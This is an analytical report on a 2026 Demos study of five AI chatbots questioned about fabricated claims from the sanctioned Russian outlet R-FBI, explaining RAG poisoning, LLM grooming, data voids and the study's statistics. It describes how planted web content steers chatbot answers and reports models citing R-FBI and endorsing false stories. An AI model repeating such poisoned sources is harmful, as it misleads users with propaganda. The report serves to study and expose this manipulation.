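# The 2026 Demos study of AI chatbots and the sanctioned Russian outlet Foundation to Battle Injustice

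## What Demos reported and the terms needed to follow it

On 27 July 2026 the British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics*, a study of how AI chatbots handle false stories from a Russian outlet under EU and US sanctions. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded the outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice (R-FBI), in 2021. It presents itself as a human rights organisation. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and questioned five AI models about them, one each from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral. In 16.6% of the answers, the model treated the material in a way that could serve the outlet's purpose. In 52% it rejected or debunked the claim in some way. These figures appear in Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, written for Euronews, which received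 the report exclusively from Demos. *AI Manipulation*, by the study's lead author, Miller (2026), gives the total as 3,000 answers, so 16.6% is roughly 500.

The claims were far-fetched. One held that Ukraine puts the bodies of its dead soldiers into meat products, and another that President Zelenskyy's cryptocurrency mining drains the national power grid. A reader might expect chatbots to reject nearly all such stories, far more than 52%. But stories this strange may go unrebutted because serious newspapers see no reason to cover them, so a chatbot that searches for one finds little except the original.

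Carl Miller, Hannah Perry and Flynn Devine wrote the report. Miller co-founded the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media, a Demos research unit now called Demos Digital. Perry is the unit's interim director, and in 2025 she led the launch of its Epistemic Security Network, a policy group concerned with the reliability of public information, according to Tech Policy Press' *Hannah Perry*.

A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, names Will Perrin as the study's funder. Neither Nilsson-Julien nor Miller mentions a funder, so the claim rests on the blogger alone and is unconfirmed. Perrin helped devise the "duty of care" behind Britain's Online Safety Act, which regulates social media platforms, and the blogger objects that he financed a paper in favour of extending such regulation to AI models. If the claim is right, it is a reason to read the policy recommendations with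 some care, but it has much less bearing on the count of answers.

### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can draw on two stores of information, and much of the argument about Demos's result turns on the difference between them.

The first is what the model learned in training. A developer runs the model over a very large amount of text, and at each step a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts the next piece of text a little better. The finished model consists of these parameters and does not include a library of the documents, so it can state that Paris is the capital of France but cannot look up the page it learned this from. Its training also covers nothing that happened after the developer stopped collecting text. If a user asks for a source, a model relying only on its training may still give one, but the title or link is sometimes made up.

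The second store is the web, or some other collection of documents, which the system searches when a user asks a question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose a user asks whether cryptocurrency mining is causing Ukraine's blackouts. The system first turns the question into one or more search queries, perhaps "Ukraine blackouts cause" and "Ukraine cryptocurrency mining power stations". A search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The system opens some of them, picks out passages that seem to match the question, and gives them to the model along with the user's words and the developer's standing instructions. The model then writes its answer from all of this and links to the pages it used. Search lets a chatbot report events that happened after its training, such as the result of yesterday's local election.

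The passages are the weak point because the model receives an extract from an established news agency and one from R-FBI in the same form, as text. If R-FBI's page describes the outlet as a human rights foundation, that description may be all the extract contains about the outlet, without the sanctions against it. The model will treat the two extracts differently only if they are distinguished by the search engine's ranking, a filter, the developer's instructions, or what the model learned about R-FBI in training.

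A false story can also enter a chatbot's answers faster through retrieval than through training, and it is easier to remove. A page published in the morning can shape an answer that afternoon, and it loses that influence once the search tool stops returning it. A story absorbed in training arrives months later, with the next model, and stays in the parameters until the developer trains the model further or replaces it. Training also affects which search queries a model writes and which retrieved passages it relies on, so both can contribute to a single answer, and a link at the bottom does not show which was responsible.

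### Names for the manipulation, and for the gap it exploits

Miller defines RAG poisoning as manipulating what models retrieve from the open internet to change their answers, for instance by fabricating source material or imitating the signs of authority that models rely on. This is done through content on the live web, without altering the model itself. For example, someone might build a site that resembles a medical charity's and publish a false report there that a regulator has withdrawn a vaccine. A chatbot that searches for the vaccine might then repeat the claim and link to the report. Security researchers also use the term more broadly, for tampering with any collection of documents that feeds a model, including a company's private archive.

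The report's own summary, as reprinted in The Living Library's *GEO for Geopolitics*, defines RAG poisoning more loosely, as any deliberate manipulation of online information that leads AI models to amplify false or misleading narratives. Read literally, that would also cover manipulation that works through training. Miller's definition is more useful because it picks out a single route. Both definitions require intent. A chatbot that repeats a false page has used a bad source, but to call the case poisoning, one must also show that somebody made or shaped the page with AI systems in mind.

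This also differs from hallucination, in which a model invents something that no source supports. *When the Internet Lies to AI*, a blog post about one such incident, makes this distinction. The system had found falsified content and summarised it without properly weighing its reliability. It had not made the story up, and there was no sign that its parameters had changed.

Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, define LLM grooming as mass-producing and duplicating false narratives online with the intent of manipulating what large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) produce. The group described the practice in a February 2025 report, and Mind Matters quotes this definition from a later passage. The researchers' example was the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda.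 A publisher on that scale can hope both that developers will collect its pages as training text and that chatbots will find them in searches.

There is some evidence for the first of these. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers take training text, and further signs that models had ingested it. The lab calls this early evidence. Developers filter such archives before using them, so a page in Common Crawl may not end up in a model's training data.

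Grooming and RAG poisoning therefore overlap but are not the same. Grooming depends on a large volume of pages, whereas one well-placed page is enough to poison retrieval. Grooming can also work through training, which RAG poisoning in Miller's sense never does. Both terms apply when a chatbot finds a Pravda page by search and repeats it.

Other writers use these terms differently. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) treats "AI grooming" and "data poisoning" as the same thing in a page on whether Russia is really succeeding or the alarm is a moral panic. UTS also notes that Australia's ABC wrote of a Pravda site trying to "poison" chatbots before the 2025 federal election. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "data poisoning" more narrowly. In its *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the term means putting content online to corrupt a model's training data, for example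 to plant a backdoor, a phrase that later triggers hidden behaviour. A false story can reach a chatbot's answer through search without this kind of sabotage.

Generative engine optimisation (GEO), which gave the Demos report its title, is the commercial practice of making content more likely to be retrieved, cited or summarised by AI systems. It grew out of search engine optimisation, which aims to move a client's pages up Google's results. A hotel chain might rewrite its website as short factual answers so that a chatbot quotes it when someone asks where to stay in Lisbon. Some sellers promise much more, and The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes a Chinese provider that guaranteed its clients a top-three place on any AI platform. GEO and RAG poisoning can use identical techniques, but they differ in whether the content is true and what its publisher intends.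 Miller told Nilsson-Julien that he was not accusing GEO companies of working for states.

A data void is a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable material. The Global Disinformation Index, which tracks disinformation on news sites, explains in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) that when mainstream coverage is missing, chatbots retrieve whatever sites do cover the topic, and these are often built to spread falsehoods. A void can exist by accident, as with a small town that no newspaper reports on. A false story can also create one by introducing a subject that hardly anyone has covered. A Lawfare article on false corruption stories from the Russian operation Storm-1516 mentions very specific names, among them the Vuni Palace hotel and casino in Cyprus. Hardly anyone had reason to write about that hotel in connection with Ukraine until the story appeared,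 so a search for both will turn up the story and its copies first.

Data voids therefore complicate the charge of poisoning. If R-FBI is the only outlet to have written about an event that never happened, a chatbot may find its page even without technical manipulation.

### Four ways to answer a false claim

A model can respond to an R-FBI story in four ways. The first is to endorse it, for example by stating as fact that officials around Zelenskyy run cryptocurrency mining farms that drain the power grid. Mistral's model did roughly this in the Demos test, and cited an R-FBI investigation in support. The second is to present the story as one side of a debate, saying that "human rights investigators" allege the mining and Kyiv denies it, which leaves the reader thinking the matter is open. Miller's main complaint to Nilsson-Julien was that the models treated lurid inventions as legitimate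 parts of a debate.

A third kind of answer discusses the subject, here Ukraine's power shortages and perhaps the talk of mining, without mentioning that the allegation comes from a sanctioned influence operation. The fourth rejects the claim by saying that no evidence supports it or by explaining where it came from.

The 16.6% combines endorsement with the false debate, and neither Nilsson-Julien nor Miller gives separate figures for the two. Separate figures would have been useful because the two categories differ considerably in seriousness. Miller writes that the combined group of answers "fulfilled the operation's objective", while Nilsson-Julien writes that they *could* serve propaganda interests. Nilsson-Julien's wording is safer because classifying answers, as the researchers did, cannot show whether readers would have believed them.

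The third group, 30.9% of the answers, is harder to interpret because the published descriptions of it differ slightly. Nilsson-Julien writes that these answers addressed the underlying topic and used the outlet as a source, but did not tell users that it was a sanctioned influence operation. Miller writes that they engaged with the operation's claims without flagging the source as sanctioned or illegitimate. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of coverage in The Observer, describes them as using the outlet's narratives without mentioning their origin. Under the first two descriptions, an answer could name R-FBI and still belong in this group if it did not explain what R-FBI is. Under the third, the answer would not name R-FBI at all, so readers could not check the source. None of the three descriptions makes clear how far these answers accepted the claims. Demos counted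 them separately from the 16.6%, and the descriptions do not support adding the two figures to conclude that nearly half of the answers served the outlet's purpose.

GDI points out that a chatbot may reasonably cite a sanctioned site if it identifies the source clearly, gives the context and debunks the claim where needed. An answer can therefore link to R-FBI and still belong in the fourth group.

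It remains unclear how often chatbots do this, and why. Demos's figure of one in six is a share of answers to questions that the researchers built from the outlet's own stories. Few people ask a chatbot about corpses in the meat supply, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different. Miller and his colleagues blame deliberate manipulation of what the models retrieve. According to the flyingpenguin post, however, their test cannot distinguish such manipulation from models reproducing stories learned in training. Data voids are a third possible explanation. The cause matters because blocking chatbots from retrieving certain sites would do little about a story that a model learned in training.

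## The Foundation to Battle Injustice and how it produces its stories

Yevgeny Prigozhin had years of experience with online propaganda when he founded R-FBI in 2021. In February 2023 he told the German magazine Der Spiegel that he had created and long run the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll farm" that worked against Hillary Clinton during the 2016 US election. He had never confirmed this before, according to The Moscow Times' *Wagner Founder Prigozhin Admits He Was Behind Russia's Infamous Troll Farms* (2023). Nazari, Buziashvili and colleagues, in *Still marching on(line)*, a study of Russian interference in Moldova's 2025 election, suggest that R-FBI is the same agency under a new name. That is doubtful, because the two organisations coexisted for about two years, until the agency closed in July 2023.

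R-FBI's stated purpose is to document human rights abuses in Western countries. Researchers at Clemson University analysed its reports from April 2021 onwards and found recurring themes of political corruption, repression, corrupt courts, paedophilia and discrimination. Its articles appeal to readers with very different politics. One accuses Ukrainian soldiers and police of torturing women, while in another an American pastor laments the loss of traditional values. Nazari and colleagues conclude that the outlet has no viewpoint of its own and looks for whatever will turn Western readers against their governments.

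Mira Terada, also known as Oksana Vovk, heads the foundation. She has managed it since Prigozhin's death, according to Jones (2025) in *Pro-Kremlin operation weaponises investigative media to claim Ukraine uses orphans*. She spent two years in a US prison for money laundering, according to *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025), in which the Italian fact-checking site Facta summarizes a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online.

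Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August 2023, two months after his failed mutiny against Russia's military leadership. R-FBI was one of his few projects to outlive him, and soon afterward it began publishing the fabricated "investigations" for which it is now known, according to gnidaproject in *Disinformation update*, the newsletter of a group that tracks Russian influence operations.

### How R-FBI builds and spreads a story

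Many of the stories start from something real. Nazari and colleagues recorded five R-FBI stories against Moldova's President Maia Sandu and her party between 19 June and 29 August 2025, ahead of the country's parliamentary election in September. One accused her of making billions from drugs, weapons and human trafficking. A video from June 2025 presented the supposed testimony of a Ukrainian journalist who was said to have been fatally injured by Ukrainian soldiers. In a later *Disinformation update*, gnidaproject suspects the video was a response to the death of Victoria Roshchyna, a real Ukrainian journalist who died under torture in a Russian detention centre.

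The allegation usually comes from a witness. In R-FBI's written investigation of Ukrainian crypto mining, the witnesses are unnamed insiders. Witnesses in its videos may appear on camera, as the alleged manager of the Kit Kat club did shortly before Germany's 2025 election. Sometimes R-FBI instead attributes the allegation to a respected person. In August 2025 it claimed that the American historian Anne Applebaum had discovered that Zelenskyy had hired a hitman to kill his intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov. Applebaum said the story was fake.

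A video with R-FBI's logo used the same trick to allege that Ukraine sends orphans, disabled people and the elderly to clear landmines. It credited the investigative outlet Bellingcat and its journalist Galen Reich, and included a screenshot of a real Bellingcat article. Jones and her colleagues at Euronews found that the article was about professional mine clearers from a charity, the Halo Trust. Bellingcat denied any part in the story, as did Galyna Polyakova, the head of a Ukrainian charity for older people, whom Reich had supposedly interviewed. The borrowed names made the video more convincing, but they also made it easy to refute, because Euronews could ask the people concerned, which it could not have done with an anonymous insider.

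The foundation then adds commentators, whom gnidaproject calls "fakesperts". Nazari and colleagues found that most of those in the Moldovan stories worked for organisations linked to the Kremlin and had no evident expertise on Moldova. Dmitry Sorokin, who appeared most often, chairs a Russian-Moldovan friendship centre and founded an intelligence firm in Russia. He commented on child exploitation, party corruption and the transit of drugs and weapons, a range that Nazari and colleagues take as a sign that he was working from scripts.

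R-FBI then presents the result as human rights work. It calls its staff "human rights activists" or "defenders", says their sources risk their safety, and often describes the victims as patients, children or prisoners. It publishes in English, German, French and Russian.

Another writer then usually republishes the story under their own name. By mid-2025 this was mainly Lucas Leiroz, a Brazilian writer who also co-chairs the BRICS Journalists Association with Terada. After R-FBI publishes an investigation on its own site, Leiroz publishes a version on VT Foreign Policy, and social media accounts link to his version. VT Foreign Policy was formerly Veterans Today, a conspiracy site with much antisemitic content, and it disclaims editorial control over its contributors. Nazari and colleagues counted 474 posts by Leiroz there since September 2023. His link to R-FBI is easy to check because his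 articles carry his byline, name the foundation as their source and link to it. He also appeared as a commentator in an April 2024 R-FBI story about Zelenskyy.

Two other sites have repeated R-FBI's material. One, The Intel Drop, claims to be an Icelandic site run by volunteers. The other calls itself the London Times, and DFRLab found possible technical ties between it and the Russian state broadcaster RT.

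Researchers at Clemson call this kind of relay narrative laundering, by analogy with money laundering. In *Infektion Evolution Digital Technologies and Narrative Laundering* (2023), they divide it into three stages: placement, which puts a story into circulation; layering, which obscures where it came from; and integration, which delivers it to the intended audience through an outlet that looks credible. R-FBI's stories undergo little layering. VT Foreign Policy names the foundation but describes it as a group of human rights activists.

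### Storm-1516 and the evidence for a link

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian influence operation that has spread false stories since August 2023, mainly to discredit Ukraine's government and weaken Western support for it. Clemson researchers first identified it in December 2023. VIGINUM documented 77 of its operations up to 5 March 2025, and the French Foreign Ministry publicly attributed them to Russian actors in 2025 (*France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries*).

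A typical Storm-1516 story begins with a staged video or a forged document. In July 2024 the operators produced an invoice purporting to show that Zelenskyy's wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought a Bugatti for $4.5 million. The carmaker confirmed that it was a forgery. Such material first appears on a throwaway account, a paid influencer's account, or a news site built for the purpose. One of these sites, EU Files, published about 200 articles in six days in the summer of 2025. Nazari and colleagues checked them all and found one original piece, a corruption story about Sandu's party. The rest were filler, apparently real news reworded by an AI system. The site stopped publishing soon afterwards. R-FBI, by contrast, keeps a permanent site and publishes under its own name.

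Warren, Linvill and colleagues (2024), in *Writers of the Storm*, concluded that Storm-1516 and the Foundation to Battle Injustice (R-FBI) behave too similarly for coincidence or shared aims alone to explain it. The best available evidence for this is in how the stories are distributed. Nazari and colleagues started with an account that had spread Storm-1516 stories during Germany's election and found that it had also shared the EU Files piece. They listed other accounts that had done the same and searched those accounts' posts from 19 June to 25 September 2025. The accounts shared much the same material. The researchers catalogued 17 false stories about Moldova and attributed 12 to Storm-1516 and five to R-FBI.

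R-FBI and Storm-1516 also have some people in common. Simeon Boikov, a Russian propagandist from Australia, was the commentator in a July 2025 R-FBI story about disabled Ukrainian veterans. According to Facta's summary of VIGINUM's report, he had also paid the owner of an X account $100 to post a Storm-1516 video of Haitians supposedly voting illegally in the United States. VIGINUM also found that the influencers who most actively spread Storm-1516 stories belonged to a circle connected with R-FBI and the BRICS Journalists Association. During 2025, R-FBI began putting its logo on videos that followed Storm-1516's format and went out through the same accounts, with no matching article on the foundation's website.

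Sharing a distribution network does not prove that the same people write the stories, however. In a 2026 issue of its newsletter, gnidaproject reported that Storm-1516's network had also promoted material associated with Rybar, a pro-war Russian media project, and with the state defence group Rostec. The network may therefore serve several clients. It is also unclear who directs R-FBI. Gnidaproject thinks the group within Russian military intelligence (the GRU) that oversees Storm-1516 probably supervises R-FBI as well. VIGINUM said it could not confirm that this GRU unit was directly involved even in Storm-1516.

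### The crypto-mining story

The story about crypto mining carries Leiroz's byline and the date 24 January 2026, and somebody posted a copy on a message board two days later. The story is very probably the investigation that Demos used. Its phrase about the "critical state" of the energy system and officials in Zelenskyy's "inner circle" is almost identical to wording in the Mistral answer that Nilsson-Julien quotes.

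In *Zelensky's crypto farms*, Leiroz (2026) says that R-FBI discovered 15 to 20 large cryptocurrency mining farms at Ukrainian power stations. He names seven stations, three of them nuclear, and claims that the farms use 10–20% of the capacity at some stations and are the main cause of the country's blackouts. Zelenskyy and his associates supposedly collect the profits.

The evidence is largely anonymous testimony. The sources include an engineer at the state nuclear company Energoatom, a technician, an energy expert and a senior official in the president's office. Leiroz also refers to documents that place farms at the seven stations, but does not explain there what they are. The photographs were supposedly taken in secret near the Kryvyi Rih thermal power station. Going by their captions, they show racks of equipment, a room and an entrance, which could be at a mining site anywhere. Two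 commentators, Warren Thornton and John Varoli, are named, but the remarks Leiroz reports from them are about corruption and wasted aid, not mining.

The technical passages seem more convincing, but their figures are inconsistent. The technician correctly calculates how much computing power 1.5 gigawatts would support and compares it with the world's total bitcoin mining. On his figures, the farms would earn roughly 16 to 27 bitcoins a day, or at least 480 a month. Yet Leiroz later puts the scheme's income at $10–20 million a month, which would require a bitcoin price of no more than about $42,000, far below the market price at the time. The number of farms does not add up either, since five to eight at each of the four thermal stations would make at least 20, before counting those at the nuclear plants.

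Much of the story's plausibility comes from a real scandal. In an operation called Midas, Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau uncovered a scheme at Energoatom in which participants allegedly laundered tens of millions of dollars. The Insider reports that those implicated included business partners of Timur Mindich, who has close personal ties to Zelenskyy, and that Herman Halushchenko, a former energy minister, resigned as justice minister. Leiroz describes this case at length and then gives several of the same men roles in the mining scheme. He also seems to reuse a figure from the real case, in which kickbacks were 10–15% of contracts. In the mining story, Energoatom's former security director receives 10–15% of the turnover.

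Leiroz leaves the war out of his account of the grid's decline. He blames underfunding, old equipment and corruption, and mentions that one company lost all its generating capacity in spring 2024 but doesn't say how. The Ukrainian fact-checking organisation StopFake notes that Russia began its widespread missile campaign against Ukraine's power grid on 10 October 2022.

It is unclear whether any fact-checker has examined this story, but fact-checkers have examined others on the same theme. Detector Media's *Lies that Ukrainians in Europe are illegally connecting to power grids* refutes a fake Euronews report that the police had arrested more than 400 Ukrainians for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency. That does not establish what happens at seven power stations in Ukraine. The case against R-FBI's story is that it lacks checkable evidence, its sums are wrong and there is a much better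 explanation for the blackouts.

### The story about soldiers' bodies

Less is known about the meat claim. According to Nilsson-Julien, the allegation was that processed human meat went to warehouses near the front and to Ukrainian retail chains. OpenAI's model cited an R-FBI article in support. It is unclear when that article appeared, what proof it offered, or whether any fact-checker has examined it.

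The nearest known refutation is of a different fake, a doctored headline about Ukrainian soldiers near Kharkiv preparing for cannibalism because they had run out of food. According to Ukrinform's *Russians use fakes to pass off their own frontline supply problems*, Russian media circulated this version, but the original headline was about Russian soldiers in the Zaporizhzhia region. Fact-checkers have also traced a broader set of stories about Ukraine mistreating the dead. *Mass deaths and organs of foreign soldiers*, from the European fact-checking and research network EDMO, connects these stories with efforts to deter foreigners from joining the Ukrainian army.

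These articles show that R-FBI's claim fits an established theme in Russian propaganda, but they do not test whether it is true. Still, a scheme on the alleged scale would need meat plants, lorry drivers and supermarkets, so others would probably have noticed it too.

### Reach before chatbots

Some of R-FBI's stories reached many people without help from AI. Euronews estimated that the video about orphans and landmines had more than 10 million views on X alone. A story dated 29 August 2025 claimed that Sandu had sent Moldovan criminals to Ukraine as executioners. It spread through at least 30 English-language channels on X and Telegram and received more than 4 million views. Most of the posts linked to the version on VT Foreign Policy.

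View counts overstate the attention such posts receive. Nazari and colleagues counted roughly 45 million views across the X posts they studied from both operations, but comparatively few likes, comments and reposts. They also saw signs that spam accounts were inflating the figures. The executioner story consistently drew more reposts than Storm-1516's material. The researchers could not establish whether any of this changed how Moldovans voted.

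Storm-1516 has had some prominent successes. In 2023 the US congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene shared its story about yachts supposedly bought for Zelenskyy, and J. D. Vance, then a senator, referred to it in a television interview. One of its weaker efforts was a fake campaign website for Sandu's party that invented promises to raise taxes and the retirement age. Posts about the site drew several hundred thousand views but only a few hundred likes and reposts.

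R-FBI's stories that failed to spread are harder to identify, because researchers mostly publish figures for those that have already spread. No view counts are available for the two stories about mining and meat, so they may have had only a small audience before Demos asked the chatbots about them.

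## How Demos tested five models and what they answered

The Demos researchers wrote questions about their 50 claims in English, German and French, three of the four languages in which R-FBI publishes, so a chatbot that searched in German could find the outlet's German version of a story. They put the questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, xAI's Grok 4.20, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and a version of Anthropic's Claude. Neither Nilsson-Julien nor Miller specifies which version of Claude. Anthropic sells several at a time, from small and cheap to large and expensive, and they may differ in how well they judge a source.

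Fifty claims, five models and three languages make 750 combinations. Miller's total of 3,000 answers is exactly four times that, so the researchers probably collected four answers for each combination. If so, they had 600 answers from each model, 1,000 in each language and 60 about each claim.

Neither writer explains where the four answers came from. The Demos researchers may have worded each question in four ways, asked the same question four times, or used two wordings twice each. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, varies the wording in its own tests, using three styles of prompt that flyingpenguin lists as innocent, leading and malign. An innocent prompt is a neutral question about the claim, a leading one is worded as if the claim were true, and a malign one is an instruction to write something that promotes it. Repeating the same question can also produce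 different answers. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it can reject a claim once and half accept it the next time.

Different wordings would show whether a user's phrasing changes the answer, while repeats would only show how consistent a model is. But different wordings would also make the overall percentage harder to interpret. If one of the four told the model to write an article promoting the claim, that wording would account for 750 answers and could in principle supply all of the roughly 500 that served R-FBI's purpose. The 16.6% would then reflect how models respond to people who want propaganda written, and would reveal little about how they respond to people who merely ask whether a story is true.

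### How the researchers may have phrased the questions

Somebody could ask about the crypto-mining story in several ways. A chatbot can answer "What is causing the blackouts in Ukraine?" by talking about Russian missiles, without ever coming across R-FBI. "Is it true that Ukrainian officials run crypto farms at power stations?" includes the allegation but leaves open whether it is true. "How much electricity do the officials' crypto farms use?" assumes the farms exist, and a search for the answer will probably lead straight to the outlet that invented them.

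There is some evidence that such differences affect the sources a chatbot uses. ISD, a London-based institute that studies extremism and disinformation, found that chatbots were more likely to cite Russian state-attributed sources when questions were biased in favour of Russia. Questions like the third one above could therefore produce a much higher figure than questions like the first, even with the same models and claims.

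Flyingpenguin objects that the Demos questions were leading and that the research team wrote all of them. The second objection is weak, because researchers who test chatbots usually write their own questions, and it would be hard to find enough real conversations about claims such as the one about corpses in Ukrainian supermarkets. Leading questions would be a serious problem, but the blogger quotes none of the questions. Nilsson-Julien reports only that the researchers based them on the narratives in the articles. Her description of the exchange about human meat suggests that the question itself mentioned the allegation. That alone would not make it leading, since a person who has just seen the story on X might well ask whether it is true.

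### Whether the models could search the web

The researchers very probably had web search switched on for at least some of the models, though neither Nilsson-Julien nor Miller says so outright. The answers contained more than 400 different links to the operation's material, and a model could hardly reproduce the addresses of so many obscure pages from its training alone.

The Mistral answer on crypto mining supports the same conclusion. Mistral released Small 3.2 in June 2025, and the R-FBI story that the answer closely resembles is dated January 2026, so the model cannot have learned the article in training. The answer's wording must have come from a search result, or from the researchers' question if they copied a phrase from the article. The dates also suggest that Demos ran at least part of the test between late January and July 2026.

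Mistral Small 3.2 is a set of parameters that anyone can download, and it cannot open a web page unless somebody connects it to a search tool. The larger companies offer search to developers as an option. Demos could have used each company's own tool where one existed, or given all five models the same one. With a shared tool, a single search engine's ranking would have affected every result. If that engine had ranked R-FBI's pages high, all five models would have looked worse than they do in the companies' own apps, partly because of the search engine.

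Any standing instructions the researchers gave the models matter for the same reason. A company normally gives its chatbot pages of such instructions, including some on how to treat doubtful sources. A developer using the bare model may give it none, or may tell it, for instance, to rely on official bodies and established news agencies. Neither account of the test mentions any instructions.

### How the answers divided

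Based on the published percentages, about 498 of the 3,000 answers served the outlet's purpose, 927 dealt with the subject without warning users about the source, and 1,560 rejected the claim. The percentages add up to 99.5%, which leaves about 15 answers unaccounted for. The models may have failed to reply in those cases, but it is equally possible that the last figure was 52.5% and was published without its decimal.

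Nilsson-Julien and Miller give no results by model or language. Nilsson-Julien reports that all five models cited R-FBI as a favourable source, so the problem was not confined to one company. But the models could have differed greatly. If they were equally bad, each would have served the outlet's purpose in about 100 of its 600 answers. The total would be the same if one model did so in 360 answers, or 60%, and the other four in fewer than 6% of theirs. In the second case, a reader would have good reason to avoid one chatbot but little reason to worry about the rest.

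The claims may have differed just as much in how often the models accepted them. The models might have accepted nearly every claim occasionally, or eight or nine claims almost every time. The second pattern would suggest that something about those stories, such as a lack of other coverage, mattered more than the models' general ability to judge a source.

One of the two answers Nilsson-Julien describes is GPT-4.1 Mini's answer about human meat, which cited an R-FBI article as evidence. She does not quote the answer, so it is hard to know whether it presented the story as fact or only as something an "investigation" supported. Either would be a bad answer about an accusation of mass cannibalism, though the first is clearly worse.

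The other answer, from Mistral Small 3.2 on crypto mining, is less ambiguous. The model supported the claim and described its source as a months-long R-FBI investigation. A reader would have come away with R-FBI's main argument and the impression that it had been checked for months.

Both examples come from small models, and they are two of roughly 500 answers. Nilsson-Julien opens her article by naming Gemini as one of the models that cited the outlet, but she does not describe any answers from Gemini, Grok or Claude. The two she chose show how bad an answer could be, but they are probably not typical, since researchers and journalists tend to pick striking examples.

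### What the three groups combine

Demos's groups combine two separate questions, whether the model accepted the claim and whether it told the user what R-FBI is. A model might reject the meat story for lack of evidence without mentioning that a sanctioned outlet invented it. Going by Nilsson-Julien's description, that answer belongs in the 52%, although the user learns nothing about the source and may trust its next story. Another model might say that R-FBI is under sanctions but still conclude that its mining allegations "raise serious questions", which warns the user but also serves the outlet's purpose. Classifying each answer separately on the two questions would have been clearer.

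The group of answers that served the outlet's purpose included endorsements as well as answers that, in Nilsson-Julien's description, treated R-FBI's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate and repeated the claims uncritically. The latter apparently had to do both, so an answer that mentioned the allegation as one view but pointed out that nobody had produced evidence might fall outside the group. That depends on what the researchers meant by "uncritically". One researcher might count a mention of Kyiv's denial as criticism, while another might see only false balance.

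A person familiar with Anthropic told Nilsson-Julien that the company's model was designed to present a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. That is sensible for a question such as whether Ukraine should hold elections during the war, but when the question is about an invented meat factory, it could lead a model to include the inventor's version as one of the perspectives.

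The 927 answers in the middle group are the least informative, because the published descriptions disagree on whether all of them used R-FBI's material. If a user asked about crypto mining and blackouts, for example, a model might have used only Reuters reports to explain that Russian missiles had damaged the grid. Under a loose reading, this answer might belong in the group because it addressed the topic without mentioning R-FBI, but there would be nothing wrong with it, since the model had no sanctioned source to disclose. If the model instead took its explanation from R-FBI and left out the name, the user would have received propaganda with no way to recognise it. The number of links does not show how many answers used R-FBI's material, because many answers can share a link. A count of the answers in the group that cited R-FBI or one of the sites that repeat its stories would help.

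InternetUA may overstate how strongly the last group of answers countered the disinformation. It says 52% of answers directly refuted it, whereas Nilsson-Julien writes that they rejected or debunked the claims "in some way". A model that says it found no reliable evidence for a claim has rejected it, but has refuted it only if it also gives a reason to think the claim is false.

Neither Nilsson-Julien nor Miller explains who classified the answers. A small team could have read all 3,000, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. Many researchers now have another AI model do this work and check a sample themselves. Whichever method Demos used, small errors could have changed the result noticeably. If 14% of the answers, or 420, truly served the outlet's purpose, and the classifier found all of them but wrongly added 3% of the other 2,580, the total would be about 497, almost exactly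 the published figure. Errors in the opposite direction would make the published figure too low. The usual precaution is to have two people classify the same sample independently and to publish how often they agreed. This would be particularly useful here because applying the word "uncritically" takes so much judgement.

### How precise the 16.6% is

Even if every answer had been classified correctly, another set of similar claims would have given a somewhat different percentage. Statisticians use the sample size to estimate how much the percentage would vary. If all 3,000 answers were independent, the standard error would be the square root of 0.166 × 0.834 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.0068. Multiplying that by 1.96 would give the usual 95% margin of about 1.3 percentage points either way, or a range of 15.3% to 17.9%.

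The 60 answers about each claim were almost certainly not independent. If R-FBI's page is the only one about a story, all five models may find it in all three languages and make the same mistake. If a fact-checker has published a prominent refutation, they may all find that instead. Each further answer about a claim therefore adds less information than the first. If the four answers for each combination of model, language and claim came from repeating a single question, the repeats probably added especially little, because a search run twice on the same day tends to return the same pages.

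The intraclass correlation (ρ) measures this resemblance. It is 0 if answers about the same claim are no more alike than answers about different claims, and 1 if every answer about a claim falls in the same group. If every claim has the same number of answers, m, the margin is multiplied by the square root of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is 60.

Neither Nilsson-Julien nor Miller gives the correlation between Demos's answers about the same claim, so any value is an assumption. A correlation of 0.2, used here for illustration, would mean that if one answer about a claim served the outlet's purpose, another answer about that claim would have a one in three chance of doing so too, compared with one in six for an answer chosen at random. That does not seem extreme for questions about a single strange story. The formula then gives 1 + 59 × 0.2 = 12.8, whose square root is about 3.6, so the margin grows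 from 1.3 points to 4.8. The 3,000 answers would give about as much information as 234 independent ones.

| Assumed correlation (illustrative) | Equivalent number of independent answers | Margin, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1.3 | 15.3–17.9% |
| 0.05 | 759 | 2.6 | 14.0–19.2% |
| 0.2 | 234 | 4.8 | 11.8–21.4% |
| 0.5 | 98 | 7.4 | 9.2–24.0% |

Claims from the same article may also resemble one another. The mining article alone could supply several, and a model that treats the article as reliable will tend to accept them all. With ten articles and about 300 answers per article, a correlation of only 0.1 within articles would produce a margin of error of more than 7 points. The formula is not very reliable with only ten articles, so the real uncertainty could be greater.

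These ranges do not account for how Demos chose its claims or for any effect of the questions' wording. The calculation treats the 50 claims as a random selection from a larger set, but the researchers picked them, and Miller himself called them "lurid". R-FBI's more ordinary stories, such as those about police violence or censorship in Western countries, might produce quite different results. A model might accept them more readily because they sound plausible, or it might find more reliable coverage of the subject and correct them.

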